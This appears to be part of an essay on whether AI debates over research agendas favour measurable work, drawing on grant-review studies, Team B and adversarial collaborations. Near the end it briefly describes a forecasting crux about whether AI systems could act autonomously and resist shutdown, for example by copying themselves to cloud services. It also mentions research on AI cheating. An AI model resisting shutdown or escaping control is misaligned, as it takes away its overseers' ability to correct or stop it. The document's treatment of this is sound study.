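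In the simplest version, a worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one, and the personal cost C depends only on the total. If the tasks pay α₁ and α₂ per unit of effort, the worker does some of both only if

α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) = α₂,

where C′ is the cost of a little more effort. An employer can't pay for what nobody measures, so α₂ = 0, and any positive α₁ draws all the effort into the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even when a good measure of the other task exists.

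An AI system that earns reward when its proposals win debates is in a similar position. An hour spent on A produces a number that the judge can see, while an hour spent on B may produce a lemma whose value the judge can't assess. Even if the laboratory never chooses A by mistake, it might still end up with few good proposals for B because nobody has worked on them.

The model's result is extreme because the model treats effort on one task as a perfect substitute for effort on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task can also help the unmeasured one when the tasks make each other easier. If A's hidden tests produced data that B's theory needed, rewarding A would help B too.

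### Novel and risky proposals in human science

Human funders also have reasons to prefer research they can explain. The Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023) argues that US agencies feel political pressure to favour such research. It cites Senator William Proxmire, who gave 168 "Golden Fleece Awards" between 1975 and 1988 to publicly funded research he found ridiculous. Such examples don't show how much the pressure changes funding. Researchers have instead measured how reviewers treat novelty and risk. These overlap with illegibility but aren't the same, since a novel idea may take only a week to test.

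In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, on a 10-point scale without knowing who wrote them. The team measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjustment for other differences, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel.

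That estimate comes from 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, because Boudreau and colleagues had the necessary background data only for proposals from the host university. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop, and when novelty was low, a little more of it raised scores. The experimenters couldn't randomise novelty or observe a proposal's true value, so the most novel proposals may have deserved their low scores.

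Reviewers may also give too much weight to risks. In an experiment with mock reviewers' comments, *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. Each side in a debate has a reason to list the other project's risks. If debate judges weigh risks in the same way, the safer project will tend to win even when both debaters argue equally well.

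Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of NIH grants and found that riskier grants were renewed less often, while more novel grants were renewed more often. They used four measures of risk, such as how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. On each measure, the renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than for the least risky tenth. They accept that funders may be right to hold risky work to a higher standard, but suspect the standard is too high, partly because the risky grants that were renewed led to more citations in patents.

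Early results can also mislead reviewers about novel work. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied the citation histories of 1,056,936 articles from 2001 and found that novel papers took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the most cited in the short run. So if a debater told the judge that hardly anyone cites B's theorems, the claim could be accurate and still reveal little about their eventual importance.

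Funders can encourage risk by giving scientists more time. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared NIH grants with awards from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports scientists over a long horizon and tolerates failure. They found that the institute's awards encouraged more risk-taking. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. But Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the comparison doesn't show that NIH reviewers punish risk. The institute also selects people rather than projects, so its scientists may have benefited from not having to defend each project in advance.

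### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

The closest evidence about AI comes from scientists who use it as a tool. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, searched 41.3 million natural-science papers published since 1980 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread from their centre. Papers that used AI spread 4.63 percent less than other papers. The papers that cited them also cited one another 22 percent less.

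Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues think AI draws research towards topics with plenty of data. This resembles the multitask model, in which individuals benefit by shifting their effort towards rewarded work and away from other work.

However, nobody chose these projects through AI debates, and most of the period predates large language models. Having plentiful data is also different from having a persuasive case, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel and had more long-term citations. Both findings could be true, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers together cover fewer topics.

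### How a debate could help agenda B

Unlike a table of benchmark scores, a debate gives B an advocate. B's debater can ask the director to count benefits that arrive after the first year, or show that A's falling count of cheating doesn't reflect a real improvement. It can also explain an obscure theorem in a page that the director can follow.

Whether this is enough depends on which proposals debate makes clearer to the judge. In the earlier example, long-horizon proposals got 9 percent of the places. Suppose debate raises the share of the variation in value that the judge can see from 20 to 40 percent for long-horizon proposals, and from 80 to 90 percent for measurable ones. Long-horizon proposals then get 28 percent of the places. If debate improves the judge's view of only the measurable proposals, the long-horizon share falls to 8 percent.

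Some preference for checkable claims is also useful. If the judge ignored missing evidence, B's debater could promise that the theory would solve alignment, and A's debater would have to promise even more. The preference still counts against B, because even a clear explanation of B's theory can't show that the theory holds for much stronger models.

Researchers could test for a bias towards legible work without waiting years for results, because the test only measures what judges choose. They could write two versions of a proposal and add an early metric that specialists consider worthless to one of them. Judges would then compare each version with the same rival, with or without a debate first. If the metric helped the proposal more with a debate than without one, that would support the hypothesis that debate favours legible work. If opponents showed that the metric was worthless and its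 advantage disappeared, that would be good evidence for the defenders of debate.

By the statistical standards used earlier for supervisors, detecting a rise in the proposal's win rate from 50 to 60 percent would take about 390 judgements of each version. Detecting a ten-point difference between the metric's effect with and without debate would take about 780 judgements in each of the four groups. The researchers would also need many different proposals, because any single one might be unusual. The test still wouldn't show whether rewarding debaters changes what they propose. To find that out, researchers would have to train proposers on verdicts and check whether their projects became shorter over successive rounds.

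### Reserving money for long-horizon work

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. A laboratory could similarly reserve, say, 30 percent of its budget for long-horizon agendas. B would then compete with other theories instead of with A. It might still lose to whichever theory was easiest to explain, and the laboratory would have to decide how much to reserve, which is partly a value judgement.

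The Austrian Science Fund has run a separate programme for high-risk research, called 1000 Ideas, since 2019. Reviewers assess anonymous applications, and a partial lottery decides among those they consider fundable. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis. Citation results varied more than in the fund's ordinary programme, and about a quarter of the award holders said their projects had missed their original aims. This suggests that the programme did fund risky work, but not that the work was more valuable on average. The grants last at most two years, so the programme is better evidence about protecting risky research than about protecting slow research.

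The laboratory could also copy the fixed wage by using debates about agendas only as advice. It would still reward debaters on questions where someone can check the verdict, but not for persuading a director to fund A. The debaters might still carry over habits from the checkable questions.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

The British Academy awards its small research grants by lottery among the applications that assessors judge to meet a quality threshold. It introduced the lottery as a trial, for simplicity and transparency, and has since extended it. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a similar system since 2013. This allowed Barnett, Blakely and colleagues to compare funded and unfunded researchers in a randomised study, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, but the study included only 88 researchers.

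The Austrian evaluation offers some evidence that lotteries change what funders support. Applicants' past citations mattered less than in ordinary funding, and signs of novelty mattered more. Vingre attributes this to the lottery, but the programme's anonymous review and explicit search for risky ideas may also have contributed.

A lottery can't help proposals below the threshold. In the earlier example, measurable projects made up 91 percent of the proposals above the threshold, so their expected share of the lottery's selections would also be 91 percent. The laboratory would need to combine the lottery with a reserved share or a lower threshold for long-horizon work.

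### Letting one enthusiastic reviewer decide

Funders usually average reviewers' scores, and *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The published study of Villum's tickets relies on interviews and surveys about risk, so it doesn't show whether the tickets pick better research.

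Haining Wang simulated the idea with 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Each rule in the table picked extra papers equal to 10 percent of the number accepted that year. The gain is the average citation percentile of the picked papers after two years, minus that of rejected papers chosen at random.

| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
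|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 points | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 points | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule is the closest to a golden ticket, and it did no better than chance. The highest single score did well, but its advantage disappeared after adjustment for the average score, because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too.

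These results are strong evidence against the idea that a lone supporter's score contains special information. They are weaker evidence against real tickets, since a reviewer with only one might use it more thoughtfully than a score reveals. Citations after two years are also a poor test of a rule meant to rescue novel work, because such work tends to be recognised late, as Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found. An average can't show whether a rule finds the occasional breakthrough.

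A laboratory could instead judge each agenda by what it would achieve if everything went well. A proposal's highest review score doesn't measure this, because it reflects one reviewer's opinion. In the earlier calculation, A was worth 10 points and B was worth 100 if its theory held up and the laboratory used it, so B would win. But a debater could then beat B by promising more. An agenda with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing 10,000 points is worth only 1 point on average, yet its best case is a hundred times better than B's. The director could prevent this by considering only best cases that independent forecasters think are at least 5 percent likely. B would qualify at the 12 percent estimated earlier, though the debaters would also be arguing about that estimate.

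## Competing teams of analysts, from Team B to modern red teams

A director who distrusted the laboratory's usual forecasters could ask a second team to argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence. Intelligence agencies have tried this for about fifty years, on questions as hard to check as the value of a research agenda. The best-documented case is Team B, a group of outside experts who challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union in 1976.

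### How Team B came about

Every year the US intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which included business executives, scientists and retired officers, thought these estimates played down the threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) reports that the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, then head of the CIA, persuaded the board to examine an estimate already under way instead. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated the proposal in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

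There were three B Teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means only the third, which became famous. Its leader, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, later defended it in *Team B* (1986). He quotes an advisory board official who said the CIA's review of its own past estimates was so damning that it "left no room for argument" against the experiment.

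Pipes wrote that he chose every member of his panel himself, with Bush's approval, but the Senate committee found that the advisory board also took an active part. The panel acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the selection deliberately favoured analysts known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimates suggested.

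The CIA's minutes of the *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They agreed the same day that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was mainly defensive. Pipes denied that the panel had reached its conclusions before analysing the CIA's material, citing its work schedule. Some members already knew the estimates well, so an early opinion could still have been informed. But they had settled on their main criticism before dividing up the work, and then had twelve weeks or less to support it.

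### What the panel claimed

The panel mainly criticized the CIA's analysts for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as one's own side does. Most American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and so thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence. The panel said the analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders agreed, and had relied on satellite pictures and other technical data while neglecting what Soviet officers wrote for one another.

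The panel argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every branch of the military. It also objected that analysts judged each weapons programme separately and dismissed each as indecisive, so they never considered the programmes' combined effect. The 40 funding decisions posed a similar problem, since anyone who reviewed them one at a time could not see the pattern.

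Some of the panel's claims were specific enough to check later. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and saw no sign that the civilian economy would limit Soviet nuclear forces in the foreseeable future. It also suggested that the Soviet navy might already have secret equipment for detecting submarines without sound.

### How the confrontation went

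Both sides wrote first drafts, met to criticise each other's work, and then revised their drafts as they saw fit. They argued their cases again before the heads of the intelligence agencies, who were about to consider the official estimate.

The Senate committee found real give-and-take in the two technical panels' meetings with the CIA's analysts and judged the panels' contribution constructive. The meeting on Soviet objectives went badly, partly because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face famous and articulate opponents. In *Team B Intelligence Coups*, the debate scholar Mitchell (2006) quotes a CIA official, Sidney Graybeal, who compared the meeting to a high-school football team playing the Washington Redskins. Mitchell also quotes Stansfield Turner, who later ran the CIA and thought its analysts had taken more extreme positions in self-defence.

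The panel finished its report at the start of December, and the official estimate followed about three weeks later. Details had leaked to the press several times during the exercise. In January 1977, Gil's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals Causes Controversy Among Observers* summarised newspaper reports that the CIA had changed its view of the Soviet Union's goal from parity to superiority.

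The real change was smaller, because the "elusive question" of whether Soviet leaders sought some form of nuclear superiority was already in the 1975 estimate, which Team B quoted. Bush wrote in a covering memo to the new estimate (which CIA staff later filed with Stoertz's *SSCI Statement on A/B Team Exercise*, 1978) that the outside experts had had "some effect" but that estimates had been growing starker for years as evidence accumulated. Bush had an interest in denying that outsiders had pressured the agency. But the Senate committee, which did not share that interest, also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around 180 degrees.

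### How the claims held up

Team B's criticism of past estimates was better than its own forecasts. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a February 1977 draft assessment by the staff who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work, found that the panel had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view. But the staff upheld the panel's charge of mirror-imaging on some subjects. In the 1960s, for example, analysts had wrongly expected the Soviet Union to be satisfied with rough parity in missiles. The staff rejected the charge on some others, including submarine detection, where they thought the analysts had reached their conclusions by analysis.

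| Team B's claim in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Past estimates wrongly assumed that Soviet planners thought like American ones | The 1977 staff review largely agreed |
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 in 1984 |
| The civilian economy would not limit Soviet nuclear forces | Spending on weapons hardly grew from 1976 to 1981 |
| The Soviet navy might have secret equipment for detecting submarines | No known system could reliably find US missile submarines in the open ocean |
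| Soviet leaders sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war | They built forces for fighting one, but feared it more than Team B thought |

The bomber figure comes from Mitchell. The spending figure comes from Anne Hessing Cahn, who criticised the panel in her part of *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1993). The best evidence for the last claim is *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), for which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed former Soviet officials and officers. They concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds that even the ability to strike first, which Team B emphasised, probably wouldn't have brought the Soviet Union any political gain.

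The worst reasoning concerned the submarines. The panel knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on new detection methods and found it hard to understand why no system had appeared. It suggested that some might therefore be in use already. Cahn and her co-author John Prados objected that the panel had treated its failure to find a system as evidence for one. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that such a system exists, and thinks US intelligence would have noticed it by now 60 percent of the time. If nobody has noticed anything, the chance should fall to

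(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9 percent.

Still, the panel reasonably objected that the official forecast of little potential for success within ten years was unusually confident, given how poorly analysts understood the subject.

The two sides sometimes drew different conclusions from the same fact. The CIA had recently raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent. Team B thought this showed how determined Soviet leaders were. The CIA's analysts thought it mostly showed that Soviet arms factories were inefficient, because their count of Soviet weapons had not changed. A judge could have learned a lot from an argument focused on that one point.

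At a joint meeting of the three panels, one participant said that intelligence errors came in cycles, with underestimation following overestimation. A CIA review in 1989 found that estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Those errors began before Team B, so it can't have caused all of them, but a second team that argued for higher estimates was poorly placed to correct them.

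### Who picked the advocates and who judged

The Senate committee supported using outside critics but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result. It recommended panels with a wide range of views. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that military agencies already took part in writing the estimates and could record their dissent.

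Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a one-sided panel was reasonable because its job was to find out why past estimates had been misleading. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have recruited people who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Pipes agreed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had tried to judge the quality of the two sides' arguments without asking which side was right, which he said nobody could do.

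Moynihan's defence works if the second team is there to find weaknesses in the first team's reasoning. It works much less well if readers treat the second team's conclusion as evidence. Suppose a panel of capable pessimists would write an alarming report 95 percent of the time if the threat were grave and 85 percent if it weren't. A reader who began with even odds should be only 53 percent confident that the threat is grave after reading the report. If a panel with mixed views would reach the same conclusion 70 percent of the time if the threat were grave and 20 percent if it weren't, the same reader should be 78 percent confident.

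A lab director who suspected the lab was neglecting agenda B could make the same mistake by asking three of B's supporters whether there was a good case for it. They would surely find one, and so would an AI debater assigned to argue for B. The director should therefore look at which of the debater's points hold up when checked, not at whether it found a case.

The exercise also lacked a judge. Under the original plan, the president's national security assistant would convene a panel of senior officials to evaluate it. According to a CIA memo, *Status of the A Team* (1977), he had not done so by 12 January 1977, eight days before the Ford administration left office. Bush had meanwhile approved the official estimate, which his own agency had helped to write. Mitchell compares the exercise with the rules for a fair debate set out by two theorists of argument, Ehninger and Brockriede, who wanted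 an outside body to decide and both sides to agree beforehand to accept its decision. Team B and the CIA's analysts had neither, and once the story leaked, each side appealed to the public.

Even a good panel of officials in 1977 couldn't have known how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984. Team B proposed a partial remedy. It wanted each major estimate to include a review of how well earlier estimates had done over the previous two to ten years, written by analysts who hadn't worked on them. It also wanted the exercise repeated about every two years, with a new team of outsiders each time. A laboratory could copy both ideas, and should review the past judgments of its second teams as well as those of its usual advisers.

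### Later second teams

Israeli military intelligence set up an office of devil's advocates after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. Its officers write papers against the prevailing assessment and can send them straight to senior decision-makers, so the people they criticise can't hold the papers back. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the office has changed a conclusion. It had existed for decades when Hamas launched its surprise attack on Israel in October 2023.

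**The Rumsfeld Commission.** In 1995 US intelligence agencies estimated that no new country would develop a missile able to reach the mainland United States within 15 years. Congress created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld to review the threat. Its members held more varied views than Team B's, yet in July 1998 they agreed unanimously that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to. A month later North Korea fired a rocket over Japan that had an unexpected third stage. The next official estimate focused more on what countries could do and less on what they were likely to do. But North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental missile until 2017. A forecast that starts from an unannounced decision is very hard to prove wrong, so a judge should ask any debater who makes one to give a date.

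Mitchell recounts that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon set up a small group modelled on Team B because political leaders thought the official assessments of Iraq were too cautious. The group studied links between terrorist groups and their backers, and Mitchell argues that its misleading findings went directly to policymakers. The official estimate of October 2002 wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented on the nuclear programme, but its dissent had little influence and got less attention than the Pentagon group's findings, which supported what leaders already suspected.

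The CIA created its Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to write speculative papers that challenge accepted views. These papers are meant to raise possibilities and don't replace the official estimate, so their effect on decisions is hard to trace.

**The bin Laden raid.** In 2011 analysts disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Some of those who had built the case put the chance as high as 95 percent, while a separate team of reviewers went as low as 40 percent. President Obama, who later described the odds as roughly even, ordered the raid. The reviewers had made him less certain without changing his decision. In the earlier example of the two agendas, the director should prefer B if its theory has more than a one in three chance of holding. Two debaters who put that chance at 40 and 95 percent would both prefer B, so settling their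 disagreement wouldn't affect the choice. It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold before the debate.

### Experiments with assigned critics

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the second team. Experiments can show this, because researchers can give some groups a critic and others none. Most have tested two methods. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two sides build rival plans on opposite assumptions and argue about them. An AI debate over agendas A and B resembles dialectical inquiry, while an AI critic that looks for flaws in one proposal resembles a devil's advocate.

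Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students analyse a company's problems. Some groups used one of these methods and others worked towards consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions of the three. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more inclined to accept the group's decision. Raters scored the quality of the groups' work, since nobody carried out the recommendations.

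*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments. Devil's advocacy worked better than giving people an expert's advice, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. A laboratory might therefore get much of the benefit from a single critic, as the experiment on weak AI judges also suggested.

An assigned critic may be less useful than a sincere one. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people who heard a sincere dissenter with people who heard someone play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas. AI debaters usually argue an assigned side, sometimes against their own stated view, and judges who know this may take their objections less seriously.

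But Team B's members were sincere, and many of their forecasts were still wrong. This doesn't conflict with the finding by Nemeth and colleagues, who measured how well people think after hearing dissent, because a mistaken dissenter can still provoke good thinking. The CIA's analysts did pay more attention to Soviet military writing in later years, although the 1977 staff review found that this change had begun before Team B. A director should probably look for a critic who really believes in the neglected agenda, but shouldn't let that critic choose the rest of the panel.

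Some agencies have tried to get the benefits of opposition from a single analyst. In "analysis of competing hypotheses", the analyst lists the possible explanations along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this method or not. The task had a correct answer in terms of probabilities, so this was a stricter test than raters' opinions. Analysts taught the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

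Such a table can hide how strong the evidence is. In the earlier example of ten studies that favoured agenda A, each result was twice as likely if A was better, but could easily have occurred if B was better. An analyst who marked every study as fitting both explanations would learn nothing from them. AI debaters who had to state how much more likely each fact was under their own account would give the judge more information.

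The experiments are short, and the participants lose nothing if they are wrong. The historical cases had enormous stakes, but there are only a few of them, and people remember them largely because of scandals and disasters. A second team that corrected a routine estimate would leave little trace. Both kinds of evidence suggest that opposition reduces goodwill. The students who argued were less satisfied with their groups, and Turner thought the CIA's analysts had hardened their views. Even when the debaters are AIs, the researchers whose agenda loses might hold a grudge, and the director will still need their help.

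A laboratory could collect better evidence by flipping a coin before each important decision to determine whether a second team reviews it. In every case, the director would write down a preferred choice beforehand. Within a year or two, the laboratory would know how often the director changed their mind after a review, compared with after extra time alone. Finding out whether the new choices were better would take much longer.

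## Settling strategy disputes with pilot experiments and conditional forecasts

Team B's forecast of about 500 Soviet bombers took eight years to check, but debaters arguing over research agendas can sometimes find a disagreement that an experiment would settle within weeks. Their debate can then end in a test, so the judge doesn't have to decide who argued better.

### From an argument to a test

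A crux is a claim on which a dispute turns, so someone who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion. A debate that ends in a test has four steps:

1. The debaters look for a crux that an affordable experiment could shed light on.
2. Each debater writes down how likely it thinks each result is, and what it would conclude from each.
3. Somebody runs the cheapest experiment on which the predictions differ enough to matter.
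4. The debaters and the judge update their views as they said they would.

In the dispute over A (the work on cheating) and B (the theory), the director should prefer B if its theory has more than a one in three chance of holding for much stronger models. Suppose B's debater puts that chance at 40 percent and A's debater puts it at 25 percent. As a test, B's team could study small models and predict which training methods will stop working on a larger model that already exists. The debaters might make these forecasts:

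| Debater | Theory passes the test | Theory holds, if it passes | Theory holds, if it fails | Theory holds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For B | 75% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| For A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The two middle columns are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens. Their average, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the overall figure. For B's debater, 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40. The director can check this without understanding the theory.

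If the theory passes the test, both debaters will put the chance that it holds above one in three, and if it fails, both will put the chance below that. The test therefore settles the choice, although the debaters may still disagree about the exact chance. They might disagree much more about whether B's team will publish a paper by March, but that question would be useless as a test if neither answer moved their estimates across one in three.

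### What a pilot is worth

A simpler example shows when a pilot experiment is worth its cost. Suppose the right agenda is worth 100 points and the wrong one 0, and A is 60 percent likely to be right. Funding A immediately is worth 60 points on average. A pilot costs 5 points and identifies the right agenda 80 percent of the time, whichever it is. If the pilot favours A, the chance that A is right rises to

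(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86 percent.

If the pilot favours B, the chance that B is right rises from 40 to 73 percent. The director should follow the pilot whichever option it favours and will be right 80 percent of the time, so the expected result is 80 − 5 = 75 points.

If the director is 60 percent sure of A, a pilot that is right only 60 percent of the time is a waste of money. Even a result favouring B would only make the two agendas equally likely to be right, so the director would never have a reason to switch from A, and the pilot's cost would leave the laboratory with 55 points instead of 60. To be worth its cost, the pilot must be right more than 65 percent of the time, or more than 95 percent if the director starts out 90 percent sure of A.

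Repeating the 80 percent pilot is worthwhile only if the first result favours B, because if it favours A, no second result would change the choice. If the two pilots' errors are independent, this rule raises the expected result to 76 points, while always running both pilots lowers it to 73.

### Why pilots mislead about slow agendas

The example assumes that the pilot is equally accurate whichever agenda is right, which is unlikely for A and B. Six weeks is long enough for A's team to get a measurable result, but B's team might prove one small theorem whether or not the theory is any good.

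Suppose the pilot favours A 95 percent of the time when A is right, but favours B only 30 percent of the time when B is right. It is still right 69 percent of the time overall, so it is just about worth running. But a result in favour of A should raise the director's confidence in A only from 60 to 67 percent. A director who mistook this for the earlier pilot would be 86 percent confident in A. And if B is the right agenda, the laboratory will fund A 70 percent of the time.

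Small budgets can make this worse. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and a theory that needs several results to work together may look worthless until the last one is found. A pilot can also refute a theory about future models more easily than confirm it. In the debaters' forecasts, failing the test lowers the probability that the theory holds to 10 percent, but passing raises it to 50 percent at most, because the larger model is still far weaker than the future models the theory is about.

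### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

Scientists have tried to settle disputes through adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. A large recent example is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which tested two explanations of how the brain produces conscious experience.

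According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, and it probably arises mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central role.

Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Some of these people were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

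Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Many prefrontal electrodes recorded the first burst, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 recorded both. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that some activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image. But it also predicted lasting synchrony between areas there, which the researchers didn't find.

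Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let each side add its own interpretation. A funder choosing between the theories would have learned that both had problems, but not which to support. The experiment also couldn't directly test either theory's mathematical or computational core, so supporters can revise their claims about brain areas and keep the rest. If B's theory failed its test, the debater defending it could similarly blame a minor assumption. The director should ask before the test which part of the theory a failure would refute.

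The test did produce a more specific dispute that researchers can pursue. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in mice and non-human primates.

### Do adversaries change their minds?

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and the rest gave complicated answers. Nobody thought the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

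Most of the scholars still thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. But all of them came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably missed the worst experiences. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that the few existing projects show that the method doesn't overcome human bias.

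One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that both sides were usually "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts". Such a finding makes a good scientific paper but is less helpful to a director who can fund only one agenda. Participants recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement before the work starts. A laboratory could add to that agreement a rule for how each result will affect funding.

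AI systems can already help set up such tests. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise two camps' claims about whether people overestimate the number of minority faces in a display. The models identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study didn't include a comparison collaboration without AI, so it isn't clear how much the models contributed.

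### Sceptics and worriers about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that no experiment can settle yet. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, and the concerned participants were experts in the field.

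The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate may have contributed little to that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

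The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate autonomously and resist being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent. One reader of the results couldn't tell whether resisting shutdown meant making copies on ordinary cloud services or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Debaters would have to settle such details before registering a prediction.

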